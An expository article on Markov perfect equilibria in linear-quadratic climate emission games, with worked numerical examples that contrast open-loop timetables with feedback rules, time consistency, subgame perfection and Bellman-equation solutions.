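# Markov perfect equilibrium in dynamic climate games: consistency over time, subgame perfection and linear-quadratic solutions

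## A game of emissions with one shared stock

A dynamic climate game is a mathematical model of countries that emit greenhouse gases into one atmosphere over many years, each deciding for itself how much to emit. In the simplest case, two countries benefit from the energy they get by burning fossil fuel. The carbon from both adds to a single stock in the air, which harms both countries and declines slowly. A country that emits one more tonne gets the whole benefit but bears only its own share of the harm. Its emissions this year also change the stock that both countries face next year, so each country must consider how the other will behave as the carbon builds up.

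Economists often solve such games for a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. This is a set of emission rules, one for each country, that depend only on the current stock. In equilibrium, no country could gain by departing from its rule, whatever the stock. The definition draws on both game theory and control theory.

### The basic model

There are N identical countries. At each moment country i chooses its emissions aᵢ, which cannot be negative, and receives a flow of payoff equal to

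αaᵢ − aᵢ²/2 − γx²/2,

where x is the stock of carbon. The first two terms are the benefit of emitting. The economists Dockner and Long (1991), in *International Pollution Control*, start one step further back: each country uses fixed amounts of labour and capital to produce a single good, its own residents consume the good, and production gives off pollution. More emissions mean more consumption, with diminishing returns. A first small unit of emissions is worth about α per unit, the marginal benefit falls to α − a as emissions rise to a, and at a = α it is zero.

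The last term is the damage, which depends on the whole stock, regardless of who emitted it. It grows with the square of the stock, so doubling the stock quadruples the damage. One more unit of stock adds γx to the damage at that moment, so each extra unit does more damage when the stock is already large.

The stock itself changes at the rate

dx/dt = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N − δx.

Everybody's emissions flow in, and natural processes remove a fixed fraction δ of the stock per unit of time. Finally, each country cares about the future but discounts it at the rate ρ, which means that it multiplies a payoff t years away by e^(−ρt) before adding it up. Country i's total payoff is

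Jᵢ = ∫ e^(−ρt) [αaᵢ − aᵢ²/2 − γx²/2] dt, taken from now to infinity.

Control theorists call x the *state* of this system, because it summarizes everything about the past that still matters physically, and aᵢ the *control* of country i. A game in continuous time whose state follows a differential equation is a *differential game*. This one is also *linear-quadratic*, because its state equation is linear and its payoffs are quadratic in the state and the controls. The survey *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (de Zeeuw, 2024) uses the same model, with β, y, s and r in place of α, a, x and ρ.

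Every calculation in later sections uses one set of numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of countries | 2 |
| α | marginal benefit of the first unit of emissions | 1 |
| γ | severity of damage | 0.045 |
| δ | rate of natural decay | 0.05 |
| ρ | discount rate | 0.05 |

These values keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of real climate damage. If a unit of time is a year, a payoff about 14 years ahead counts half as much as one today, and about half of any carbon emitted today is gone by then. A country's benefit from emitting peaks at 0.5 per year, when a = 1. In this example, damage to each country exceeds that level once the stock passes about 4.7, which is fairly small.

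A *steady state* is a stock at which total emissions equal natural decay, so the stock stays constant. If each country in the example emits 0.1 forever, the inflow is 0.2, and decay equals this inflow when 0.05x = 0.2, which gives x = 4. From any other starting level, the stock moves towards 4, closing half of the remaining gap about every 14 years. When emissions respond to the stock, the steady state and the speed of approach both depend on how strongly they respond.

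### Timetables, rules and memories

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing emissions throughout the game. The rule can use only information that the government observes and is willing to act on, and the literature distinguishes three cases.

An *open-loop strategy* fixes emissions as a function of the date alone. For example, a government might plan to emit 0.4 a year for the next decade and 0.2 a year after that, however much carbon is in the air by then.

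A *Markov strategy*, or feedback rule, gives emissions as a function φ(x) of the current stock. A government using one measures the stock each year and reads its emissions off a published schedule, regardless of who emitted the carbon. The schedule does not depend on the date because the basic model has no final year and its parameters never change, so for a given stock the government faces the same problem in 2030 as in 2060.

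A *history-dependent strategy* can also depend on who did what in the past. The best-known kind is the trigger strategy, in which a government keeps to the agreed level of emissions as long as the other does, but goes back to pursuing its own interest if the other ever exceeds that level. Dockner and Long describe trigger strategies, then set them aside in favour of Markov rules.

Two pasts that end with the same stock show the difference between the last two kinds. In one, the neighbour kept its promises. In the other, it cheated, but good luck or heavier cuts elsewhere made up for it. A government with a Markov strategy emits the same amount in both cases. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, count this among the attractions of the restriction to Markov strategies, because only those parts of the past that still affect payoffs can influence behaviour.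 It is also a limitation, since a government that cannot respond to cheating as such cannot threaten to punish it.

### Equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, the strategies s₁*, …, s_N* form a Nash equilibrium if for every country i and every alternative strategy sᵢ

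Jᵢ(s₁*, …, sᵢ*, …, s_N*) ≥ Jᵢ(s₁*, …, sᵢ, …, s_N*).

This condition does not guarantee a good outcome. Starr and Ho (1969) illustrate this with the prisoners' dilemma in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*. Two prisoners each decide whether to give evidence against the other. If both keep silent, they serve two years each, and if both talk, they serve five. If only one talks, that one serves one year and the other serves ten. Talking is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both serve five years, although they would serve only two if both kept silent. Countries sharing an atmosphere are in a similar position, except that they choose again at every moment and the effects of each choice persist in the stock.

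With two players, a fixed timetable and a rule can lead to different emissions, whereas for a single decision-maker in a world without surprises, the best timetable and the best rule lead to the same emissions. Starr and Ho (1968) showed how the two kinds of strategy can differ with a small example in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*. Their game has two stages, and at each stage each player picks one of two actions, trying to keep total cost low. If both players fix their actions for both stages at the start, their equilibrium costs are 3 and 2. If they choose the second action after seeing where the first has led, and each expects the other to do the same, their equilibrium costs are 4 and 4.

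The outcome with costs of 3 and 2 is still possible in the second version, but the first player would abandon it. By switching its first action, that player moves the game into a state where the opponent's best second action is different, which lowers the first player's cost from 3 to 2. Against an opponent tied to a timetable, the same switch would have raised the cost to 4. The second player has a similar incentive to switch, and both end up worse off. Similarly, when one country in a climate game emits a little more, the carbon stock rises. The other countries change their emissions in response if they follow Markov rules, but not if they follow timetables.

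A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains from some moment onwards, given everything that has happened up to then. In the basic model, payoffs and decay from any date onwards depend on the past only through the stock x, so two subgames that begin with the same stock are identical. *Subgame perfection* requires strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody expected to reach. A Markov perfect equilibrium meets this requirement.

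### Two benchmarks

An equilibrium stock of 5 or 10 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Two outcomes serve as benchmarks, and neither requires a country to guess what another will do.

Under *full cooperation* the countries choose all emissions jointly to maximise the sum of their payoffs, J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N. Each country's benefit from emitting enters the sum once, while the damage from the common stock enters N times because every country suffers it. A cooperating country therefore weighs the harm its carbon does to everybody. Long (1992), in *Pollution Control*, uses this solution as a benchmark and doubts that real governments could achieve it, given the costs of coordination. Dockner and Long point out that full cooperation is also not an equilibrium, because without a binding agreement or threat, a single country gains by emitting more if the others stick to the cooperative plan.

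Under *business as usual*, the opposite extreme, each country ignores all damage, including the damage to itself, and emits until a further unit brings no benefit, which happens at a = α. In the running example each country then emits 1 a year, and the stock rises towards 2/0.05 = 40. At that stock each country suffers damage of 36 a year in return for a benefit of 0.5. In a Nash equilibrium, a self-interested country that looks ahead cuts its emissions to limit the damage to itself and ignores only the harm to others.

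### Where the model comes from

Isaacs began the study of differential games in 1954, and the early work dealt mostly with pursuit and evasion, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Starr and Ho extended the theory in 1969 to any number of players whose interests only partly conflict. They singled out the linear-quadratic game as the case in which one can find the equilibrium by solving ordinary differential equations, and they suggested applying the theory to economics, with an example about the dividends of competing firms. According to de Zeeuw, repeated games, in which players face the same situation each time, dominated economists' discussion of dynamic games for years, although a stock of capital, fish or pollution changes over time.

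The term "Markov perfect equilibrium" came later, from work on oligopoly. Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I*, studied two firms that take turns setting a price or a quantity, which each must then keep for a short time. A firm about to move considers only its rival's current commitment, since nothing earlier affects profits from then on. They called an equilibrium in such strategies a Markov perfect equilibrium. The term had appeared in print a year earlier, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (1987), because the third paper was published first. Writers on differential games had already been calling much the same thing a feedback equilibrium, and both names are still used.

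Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw published a pollution game in a control-theory journal, *A differential game of international pollution control* (1991), and a longer treatment for economists, *International Aspects Of Pollution Control* (1992), which had circulated as a discussion paper since 1990. They compare the outcome when countries choose production and emissions considering only their own net benefits with the outcome of a joint choice. In 1992, Long worked out the open-loop equilibrium for two governments and found more pollution than under cooperation. He added that Markov perfect equilibrium would be the appropriate concept for governments unable to commit themselves, but did not compute one. Dockner and Long did so in their 1991 working paper, whose journal version, Dockner and Long (1993), became a standard reference for the two-country quadratic model.

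### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, damage depends on the current stock of carbon in the air, with no lag while the oceans warm, and carbon leaves the atmosphere at one constant rate. Later papers add more climate science. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) keeps quadratic benefits and damages and Markov strategies, but its state variable is temperature, which rises in proportion to cumulative emissions. Heat never decays in this model, so the temperature can settle only if total emissions fall to zero, whereas in the basic model countries can go on emitting as much as nature removes. The paper also adds chance, which the basic model leaves out, by allowing for tipping, a sudden and permanent worsening of damage that becomes more likely as the temperature rises past a threshold.

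The economy is equally simple. Labour and capital are fixed, so no country can grow, build cleaner power stations or develop better technology; Long had already listed such investment as a gap to fill. Residents consume what their own country produces, so there is no trade, and a country that cuts its emissions need not worry that production will move abroad. Distance doesn't matter either, because a unit of pollution does the same harm wherever it is emitted. *A dynamic theory of spatial externalities* (2021) therefore calls the spatial dimension of such common-stock games "simply metaphorical". Treating harm as independent of location is a fair approximation for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, but would be a poor one for acid rain.

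The assumption that all countries are alike is harder to defend. Some may even gain from warming, as Long observed. *An integral transformation approach to differential games* (Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues, 2025) models a "global north" and a "global south" that can differ in patience and in vulnerability to the climate, with transfers between them. In its numerical example, the south emits more than the north when the two are equally vulnerable. When the south is more vulnerable, the north emits more and total emissions are higher. A model with identical countries cannot produce such results, but it is easier to solve because, when all countries use the same rule, a single equation for one country's payoff replaces N linked ones.

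## Why a Markov perfect equilibrium survives surprises and a fixed plan does not

The basic model has no randomness, so if every country follows its equilibrium strategy, the carbon stock follows a single path that they can all calculate in advance. A real stock can leave that path because of a severe fire season, an error in measuring emissions, or a government that breaks its commitments for a few years. Countries still want to follow their strategies afterwards if those strategies are Markov rules, but generally not if they are fixed timetables.

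### Weak and strong time consistency

Let G(T, x) be the game that begins at date T with stock x and has the same countries, payoffs and decay as the original game, G(0, x₀). Suppose the strategies s* = (s₁*, …, s_N*) form a Nash equilibrium of G(0, x₀), and the stock follows the path x*(t) when all countries use them. The continuation of s* is the part that applies from date T onward.

- s* is *weakly time consistent* if, for every date T, its continuation is a Nash equilibrium of G(T, x*(T)).
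- s* is *strongly time consistent* if, for every date T and every stock x, its continuation is a Nash equilibrium of G(T, x).

The weak condition covers only the stocks that the countries reach by following the plan, while the strong condition covers every stock. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, takes both definitions from a 1989 paper by the control theorist Tamer Başar and states the strong one in terms of the past, requiring that the continuation be an equilibrium whatever permissible strategies the players used before T. Cellini, Lambertini and Leitmann (2004), in *Perfect Uncontrollable Differential Games*, state it in terms of the state, as above. In the basic model the two versions nearly coincide, because the past matters only through its effect on the current stock. The state version is slightly stronger because it also covers stocks that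 the countries could not have produced. Since emissions cannot be negative, the countries cannot bring the stock below x₀e^(−δT) by date T, but an unusually large uptake by the oceans could.

An equilibrium that fails even the weak condition is *time inconsistent*. Some country wants to change the plan even though everybody has kept to it and the stock is where they expected it to be. This can happen in games where a leader announces its plan before the others choose theirs, but not when countries choose timetables simultaneously and the timetables form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that at date T a country could improve on the rest of its timetable, given the rest of the others' timetables. At date 0 it could then have chosen the old timetable up to T and the improved one from T on. Its payoff would have been the same before T and higher after, so the original timetable was not a best reply.

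That argument works only if the stock at T is x*(T). At any other stock, a change of plan that helps the country from T onward might not have helped on the original path, so it doesn't show that the country could have chosen better at date 0. Open-loop equilibria are therefore always weakly time consistent but may not be strongly time consistent.

According to *On the Volatility of Optimal Control Policies* (2020), strong time consistency immediately implies subgame perfection, but weak time consistency does not.

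### The proof of subgame perfection

Maskin and Tirole define a Markov perfect equilibrium as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players use Markov strategies, so subgame perfection is part of their definition. Writers on differential games usually require only that each country's rule be a best reply to the others' rules from every stock, which looks weaker. Proving subgame perfection from this condition takes a short argument, because the rules must also withstand deviations by a country that bases its actions on who did what in the past.

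The past matters only through the stock x. Viewed from date T, country i's total payoff is a constant, which it has already received, plus its later payoff multiplied by the positive number e^(−ρT). Neither the constant nor the multiplier changes how the country ranks its options, so it faces the same decision after any two histories that end with the same stock. Maskin and Tirole use a similar comparison to determine what should count as the state in a general game, where the state is not given in advance. They group two histories together if a player's payoffs after one equal a positive multiple of its payoffs after the other, plus a term that its own actions do not affect.

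Next, suppose that all the other countries follow Markov rules φⱼ(x). Country i then chooses its emissions to maximise its own payoff while the stock changes at the rate

dx/dt = aᵢ + Σφⱼ(x) − δx, with the sum taken over the other countries.

From country i's point of view, the others' rules work like an additional natural process that adds carbon at a rate depending on the stock, so the country faces an ordinary control problem with one decision-maker. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, set up each country's problem this way in their analysis of a climate game, and they let the country choose among all emissions paths, including those that no Markov rule would generate.

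If the other countries react only to the stock and there are no chance events, country i cannot improve on its best emissions path by making its emissions depend on history. For example, it might emit heavily for ten years and then cut back only if its neighbour has done so too. This strategy still results in one particular path of emissions. Country i's control problem already lets it choose that path, so the strategy cannot beat the best one.

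A Markov rule can generate the best path because of Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. As Hungerländer states it, whatever the initial state and time, the remaining decisions must be optimal from there on. Country i faces the same problem at a stock of 3 whenever and however the stock reached 3. Its best emissions at that stock therefore depend on the stock alone, or can be chosen that way if several choices are equally good. Gitmez (2017), in *Recitation 6 Notes* for a course at MIT, gives the general result for games played in discrete stages: if all other players use Markov strategies, at least one of the remaining player's best responses among all strategies is a Markov strategy.

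In continuous time, a player's best reply might jump at some stock level, and for a long time theorists could not guarantee that payoffs were well defined when rules jump. Jaakkola and Wagener solve this problem for games with a single state variable that harms every player. They prove that each player has exactly one Markov best reply to almost every combination of the others' rules, even if those rules jump at a finite number of stock levels.

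In a Markov perfect equilibrium φ₁, …, φ_N, any history ends at some date with some stock x. If the other countries keep using their rules in the subgame that follows, country i's rule is a best reply from x, because the definition requires it to be one at every stock, and no history-dependent strategy does better. The same holds for every country, so the rules form a Nash equilibrium of this subgame. Since the history was arbitrary, they form one in every subgame. The countries therefore have no reason to abandon their rules, even after cheating, mistakes or a sudden release of carbon from thawing ground.

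The proof covers surprises in the stock, but not a discovery that damage is twice as severe as everybody thought, because the countries would then be playing a game with a different γ. It also does not cover shocks that recur often enough for countries to expect them, because each country's forecast of the stock would then have to allow for them. In both cases the old rules may no longer be an equilibrium, and the countries would have to work out new ones.

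### A rule for every state

The proof depends mainly on the condition "at every stock". Strategies that depend on the state can form a Nash equilibrium from the initial state without being optimal in states that nobody expects to reach. The two-stage game of Starr and Ho is small enough to show all the possibilities, and de Zeeuw gives its full cost tables.

The game starts in state 0, where each player chooses 0 or 1. Their choices determine the first-stage costs and the next state, in which each player again chooses 0 or 1. Each pair of costs below lists player 1's cost first.

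| Actions of players 1 and 2 | First-stage costs | Next state | Costs in state 1 | Costs in state 2 | Costs in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2 | 5, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 4 | 4, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 2 | 1, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

We find the perfect equilibrium by solving the second stage first. In state 1, player 1 prefers action 1 whatever player 2 does, because it lowers player 1's cost from 5 to 4 or from 2 to 1, depending on player 2's action. Player 2's best response is 0, and the costs are (4, 1). In state 2, player 2 always prefers 1, player 1 responds with 1, and the costs are (0, 3). In state 3, player 2 always prefers 0, player 1 responds with 0, and the costs are (2, 2). The players add these costs to the first-stage costs and compare the totals when they choose their first actions.

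| | Player 2 starts with 0 | Player 2 starts with 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 starts with 0 | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Player 1 starts with 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 3 |

The only equilibrium of this table is the cell with costs (4, 4). At (3, 2), player 1 would switch to 0 to reduce its cost to 2. At (2, 5), player 2 would switch to 1 to reduce its cost to 4. At (5, 3), either player could reduce its cost by switching.

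If the players instead fix both actions at the start, the only equilibrium has player 1 choosing 1 twice and player 2 choosing 0 twice. The game moves to state 1, and the total costs are (−1 + 4, 1 + 1) = (3, 2). These timetables are weakly time consistent, because the actions 1 and 0 are also the equilibrium of state 1, where the players end up. They are not strongly time consistent. If an accident put the game in state 2, player 2 would want to play 1 instead of the planned 0 and pay 3 instead of 4. In state 3, player 1 would want to play 0 instead of 1 and pay 2 instead of 4. (In the text de Zeeuw names states 1 and 2 as the ones where the planned actions fail, but the tables show that they are 2 and 3.)

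Finally, suppose the players can make their second action depend on the state. A player's own first action rules out one of the three states, so a strategy consists of a first action and an action for each of the two remaining states. De Zeeuw lists all combinations and finds three equilibria.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Total costs | State where a player would want to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 in states 1 and 2 | 0, then 0 in states 1 and 2 | 3, 2 | state 2 |
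| 0, then 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3 | 1, then 0 in states 2 and 3 | 4, 4 | state 2 |
| 0, then 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3 | 1, then 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3 | 4, 4 | none |

All three pairs of strategies let actions depend on the state, but only the pair in the last row is perfect. The equilibrium with costs (3, 2) is the open-loop equilibrium in a different form. It is an equilibrium because player 2's strategy prescribes action 0 in state 2, so player 1 would incur a higher cost by steering the game there. But if the game did reach state 2, player 2's cost would be 4 from playing 0 and 3 from playing 1. Player 1 therefore has no reason to believe that player 2 would play 0 unless player 2 can commit to it beforehand, and both players would be better off if it could. The pair in the middle row leads to the same actions and costs as the perfect equilibrium. It fails to be perfect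 only because of player 2's choice in state 2, which play never reaches.

*Time consistency and Stackelberg games* (Buratto, 2023) gives a continuous-time example in which the flaw would cause large losses. Each of N players controls a variable u, and the state x changes at a rate equal to the sum of their controls. The players want x to be zero at a fixed final date and dislike effort, so each minimizes the square of the final state plus its own u² added up over time. The state starts at zero. Suppose that all players adopt the rule u = x. As long as x is zero, the rule tells them to do nothing, so this sum is zero for every player and no player can do better. The rule is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it depends on the state.

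With two players, suppose a shock moves the state to 1 when one unit of time is left. Both players then push it further from zero, to about 7.4 by the end, at a cost of 68 each. If one player did nothing instead, that player's cost would be 7.4. The perfect rule is u = −x/(1 + (2N − 1)τ), where τ is the time left, and it pulls the state back towards zero at a cost of 0.25 each. Both rules prescribe u = 0 at x = 0, so without a shock an observer could not tell which rule the players were using.

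### The open-loop equilibrium of the basic model

The usual tool for finding an open-loop equilibrium is the *maximum principle*, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed for control problems. It replaces the choice of a whole emissions path with a smaller choice at each moment. The *costate* λᵢ(t), the marginal value of the stock to player i, links these choices over time.

The costate is the change in country i's payoff from date t onwards, valued at date t, if the stock at that date were one unit larger. Carbon does harm, so λᵢ is negative, and −λᵢ is the shadow cost of the stock along the planned path. Using this price, define the Hamiltonian

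Hᵢ = αaᵢ − aᵢ²/2 − γx²/2 + λᵢ(a₁ + … + a_N − δx).

The first three terms are the payoff at that moment. The last is the rate at which the stock is changing, multiplied by the price of a unit of stock. The maximum principle requires two things of country i's plan. At each moment aᵢ must maximise Hᵢ, which means that α − aᵢ + λᵢ = 0, or

aᵢ = α + λᵢ.

In words, the country emits up to the point where the marginal benefit α − aᵢ equals the shadow cost −λᵢ. If the shadow cost exceeds α, it emits nothing. The costate must also change over time at the rate

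dλᵢ/dt = (ρ + δ)λᵢ + γx.

This second condition is easier to understand in its solved form:

−λᵢ(t) = ∫ e^(−(ρ+δ)(s−t)) γx(s) ds, taken from t to infinity.

If country i adds a unit of carbon at date t, a fraction e^(−δ(s−t)) of it is still in the air at each later date s. Each remaining unit adds γx(s) to the damage at that date, which the country discounts by e^(−ρ(s−t)). The sum of these discounted damages over all later dates is the shadow cost. Other countries affect this cost only through the forecast path x(s). Their emissions are fixed in advance, so country i's extra carbon does not change them.

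All countries are alike, so they share one costate λ, and two equations describe the equilibrium:

dx/dt = N(α + λ) − δx and dλ/dt = (ρ + δ)λ + γx.

The initial stock is given. The initial value of λ is not, but only one choice leads to a steady state, and from any other the costate grows without limit. Setting both rates of change to zero gives λ = −γx/(ρ + δ), and then

x = Nα(ρ + δ) / (Nγ + δ(ρ + δ)),

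which is the steady state that de Zeeuw reports. In the running example it is 0.2/0.095, or about 2.11, against 40 under business as usual. The shadow cost there is 0.947, and each country emits 0.053 a year.

The speed of approach comes from the negative root of r² − ρr − (Nγ + δ(ρ + δ)) = 0, which is −0.284 in the example. The gap between the stock and its steady state therefore halves about every 2.4 years. If the atmosphere is clean at the start, each country's timetable is

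a(t) = 0.053 + 0.247e^(−0.284t),

so emissions begin at about 0.30 a year and decline towards 0.053 as the stock builds up.

### After the stock jumps

Suppose the countries have followed these timetables for a long time. The stock is at 2.11, and the timetables keep each country's emissions at 0.053 forever. Then an unforeseen release of carbon lifts the stock to 2.5.

The timetables do not depend on the stock, so they still set each country's emissions at 0.053. If both countries follow them, the gap between the stock and 2.11 halves every 14 years. In an open-loop equilibrium recalculated from a stock of 2.5, each country would start at only about 0.006 and raise its emissions to 0.053 as the stock fell, so the gap would halve every 2.4 years. Emissions would start lower because each further unit of carbon does more damage when the stock is higher, which makes the shadow cost higher than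 in the old plan.

After the shock, the old plan is no longer a best reply to itself. If country 2 is certain to keep emitting 0.053, country 1 does best to emit nothing for a little over half a year and then stay below 0.053 while the stock declines. This raises its total payoff by about 0.012 from the −1.37 it would get by keeping to the plan. The gain is small because the shock was fairly small, and for moderate shocks it grows roughly with the square of the jump. Any gain at all shows that the old timetables are no longer an equilibrium, and hence that they were never strongly time consistent. Jaakkola and Wagener, who leave open-loop strategies out of their analysis, call this lack of robustness to one-off shocks a well-known weakness.

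The countries could recalculate the plan whenever the stock surprises them. Along every open-loop path in the example, emissions and the stock satisfy a = 0.299 − 0.117x, as long as the right-hand side is positive. Countries that recalculated continually would therefore act as if they were following this equation as a Markov rule. But the rule is not a Markov perfect equilibrium, because each country would recalculate on the assumption that the other never will.

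Cellini and Lambertini (2005), in *Weak and Strong Time Consistency in Differential Oligopoly Games with Capital Accumulation*, identify what the calculation leaves out. When rivals' actions depend on the state, the equation for the costate contains an additional term for the effect of the state on those actions. In the basic model it becomes

dλᵢ/dt = (ρ + δ − Σφⱼ′(x))λᵢ + γx,

where φⱼ′(x) is the slope of country j's rule and the sum again runs over the other countries. If country 2 really follows the line above, it cuts its emissions by 0.117 for every extra unit of stock. For country 1, an extra unit of carbon then seems to disappear at a rate of 0.167 a year instead of 0.05, and its shadow cost falls. Country 1's best reply is to emit more until the stock reaches about 2.55, at which point country 2 stops emitting completely. Country 1 then emits 0.128 a year, and its net loss is 0.027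 a year instead of 0.048. Country 2's loss rises from 0.048 to 0.147. A Markov perfect equilibrium has to take such reactions into account from the start.

### When the timetable is perfect after all

The open-loop plan fails after a shock because the shadow cost depends on the stock. With damage that is linear in the stock it does not. Replace γx²/2 in the basic model with κx, so that an extra unit of carbon adds the same amount κ to the damage at each moment, whether the air is clean or dirty. The costate equation becomes dλ/dt = (ρ + δ)λ + κ, and its only solution that does not grow without limit is the constant λ = −κ/(ρ + δ). Each country emits

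a = α − κ/(ρ + δ)

at every date and every stock, provided that this is not negative.

Boucekkine and colleagues, whose two-country climate model has linear damage, solve it by removing the stock from the payoffs. Applied to the basic model with linear damage, their method gives

Jᵢ = −κx₀/(ρ + δ) + ∫ e^(−ρt) [αaᵢ − aᵢ²/2 − κ(a₁ + … + a_N)/(ρ + δ)] dt.

The method counts all the damage a unit of carbon will ever do, κ/(ρ + δ), when a country emits it. The initial stock appears only in the first term, which no country can still influence. The rest is a separate game for each moment, in which a country's best emissions don't depend on what the others emit. Boucekkine and colleagues prove that, when nothing constrains the stock itself, an open-loop equilibrium of a game with this structure is an equilibrium from every initial stock and is automatically Markov perfect. The additional term that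 Cellini and Lambertini found vanishes here, because a rule that prescribes the same emissions at every stock has a slope of zero.

To compare the two kinds of damage in the running example, we can set κ to 0.0947, the marginal damage in the quadratic version at its open-loop steady state. Each country then emits 0.053 a year, and the stock again settles at 2.11. It gets there much more slowly from a clean atmosphere, since the countries start at 0.053 instead of 0.30. When a shock lifts the stock to 2.5, they keep emitting 0.053, and neither can gain by doing anything else. The extra carbon makes both countries poorer, but it does not change the damage they would suffer from a further unit of emissions.

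By Maskin and Tirole's criterion, the stock in this version of the game is not relevant to the countries' decisions, because histories that end with different stocks give payoffs that differ only by a constant. A strictly Markov strategy would therefore have to ignore the stock, but writers on differential games usually allow rules that depend on it. Even when such rules are allowed, Boucekkine and colleagues show that under certain conditions at most one Markov perfect equilibrium exists among rules that are straight lines in the state. They do not rule out further equilibria with curved rules.

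Games whose open-loop equilibrium is perfect in this way are called *state-redundant*. Cellini and colleagues credit this term to Mehlmann and to Fershtman (1987), and also call them perfect games. Their example outside environmental economics is two firms that advertise to win market share. A firm's profit and the rate of change of its market share are both linear in that share, so the value of an additional customer does not depend on how many customers the firm already has. Its best advertising effort therefore depends only on the date.

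A player's best action can depend on the state even when the condition that determines it does not contain the state, because the costate in that condition may depend on the state. Cellini and colleagues propose identifying state-redundant games by checking whether the condition contains the state, and remark that a Hamiltonian that is a sum of separate terms in the actions and the states is sufficient. Taken literally, this remark would wrongly classify the basic model as state-redundant. Its Hamiltonian contains no product of aᵢ and x, and the condition aᵢ = α + λᵢ does not contain the stock, but with quadratic damage the costate λᵢ depends on the stock, so the best action does too. Cellini and Lambertini show the same problem a year later in a game between firms that build up capital through costly investment. The condition for the best investment contains only the costate, but the costate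 depends on the capital of every firm, and the open-loop equilibrium is only weakly time consistent.

Linear damage makes the algebra easier, and it can also be a fair approximation. Boucekkine and colleagues argue that temperature rises less than proportionally with the stock of greenhouse gas, while damage rises more than proportionally with temperature. These two effects work against each other. The basic model's quadratic damage assumes that the second effect dominates, so an extra tonne does more damage when the stock is already high. Countries that believe this have a reason to look at the stock before they decide how much to emit.

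## Solving the linear-quadratic game step by step

To choose its emissions at a given stock, a country must know the value to it of possible future stocks, which depends on how all countries will behave at those stocks. Dynamic programming solves for the emission rules and these values together. The *value function* V(x) is the discounted payoff a country receives from now on when the stock is x and every country follows its equilibrium rule. In the basic model, V is a quadratic function of x whose three coefficients are found by solving one quadratic equation and two linear ones.

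### The Bellman equation

Suppose that the stock is x, that the other N − 1 countries follow a Markov rule φ(x), and that country i is deciding what to emit during a short period of length h. It collects the current payoff for that period and then holds a position worth V at the new stock. By Bellman's principle of optimality, it can assume that it will act optimally from then on. For small h, therefore, approximately

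V(x) = max { (αa − a²/2 − γx²/2)h + e^(−ρh) V(x + h·dx/dt) },

where the maximum is over the country's own emissions a, and dx/dt = a + (N − 1)φ(x) − δx.

When h is small, e^(−ρh) is close to 1 − ρh, and the value at the new stock is close to V(x) + V′(x)h·dx/dt. Multiplying the two and dropping everything of order h² leaves V(x) + h[V′(x)dx/dt − ρV(x)]. Now V(x) stands on both sides and cancels. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation*, or Bellman equation for short:

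ρV(x) = max { αa − a²/2 − γx²/2 + V′(x)[a + (N − 1)φ(x) − δx] }.

De Zeeuw derives it this way, and Huang (2019) takes the same limit line by line in *Applications of the differential game framework with the linear-quadratic form*.

The equation resembles a pricing rule for an asset. If V is the price of the country's position, an owner who discounts at the rate ρ requires a return of ρV a year. The first three terms on the right are the dividend, which is the current payoff. The last term is the capital gain, the rate at which the price changes as the carbon stock changes. In the climate game, this term is a loss whenever the stock is rising, because V′(x) is negative. The loss per unit of carbon added, −V′(x), is the shadow cost of the stock.

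The expression in braces is the Hamiltonian of the open-loop problem with V′(x) in place of the costate λ. De Zeeuw shows that the two methods are equivalent for a single decision-maker, since differentiating the Bellman equation with respect to x gives the costate equation. With several countries, differentiation also produces a term that the open-loop calculation omits, which involves the slope of the other countries' rules.

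### Matching the powers of x

The first step is to maximise. The derivative of the braces with respect to a is α − a + V′(x), so the country emits

a = α + V′(x),

as long as this is not negative. As in the open-loop problem, marginal benefit equals shadow cost. The second derivative is −1, so this is a maximum.

All countries are alike, and in a symmetric equilibrium the others' rule φ(x) is also α + V′(x). Substituting it for everybody's emissions removes the maximum from the equation:

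ρV = α²/2 + NαV′ + (N − ½)(V′)² − δxV′ − γx²/2.

This is a differential equation for V. Instead of solving it by integration, economists usually guess the form of the answer and check whether it fits. The guess here is

V(x) = −px²/2 − qx + c,

with three unknown numbers p, q and c. Then V′(x) = −px − q, and the rule is the straight line a = α − q − px. The coefficient q is the shadow cost of carbon when the atmosphere is clean, p is the amount by which the shadow cost rises with each unit of stock, and c is the value of starting with a clean atmosphere.

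With this guess, both sides of the equation are quadratics in x. They can agree at every stock only if the coefficients of x², of x and of the constant agree separately:

- from x²: (2N − 1)p² + (ρ + 2δ)p − γ = 0
- from x: q = Nαp / (ρ + δ + (2N − 1)p)
- from the constant: c = (α − q)(α − (2N − 1)q) / (2ρ)

The equations can be solved in order, because the first contains only p and the second only p and q. The marginal benefit α does not appear in the first equation, so richer countries with a larger α emit more at every stock but cut their emissions by the same amount when the stock rises by one unit.

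The guess works because, if V is quadratic, V′ is linear, so (V′)² and xV′ are both quadratic, like the damage term. A cubic V would fail because (V′)² would contain an x⁴ term, with nothing on the left-hand side to match it. In general, if V is a polynomial of degree m, (V′)² has degree 2m − 2, which equals m only when m = 2. The damage must also be quadratic, because no other term in the equation could match a term in x³.

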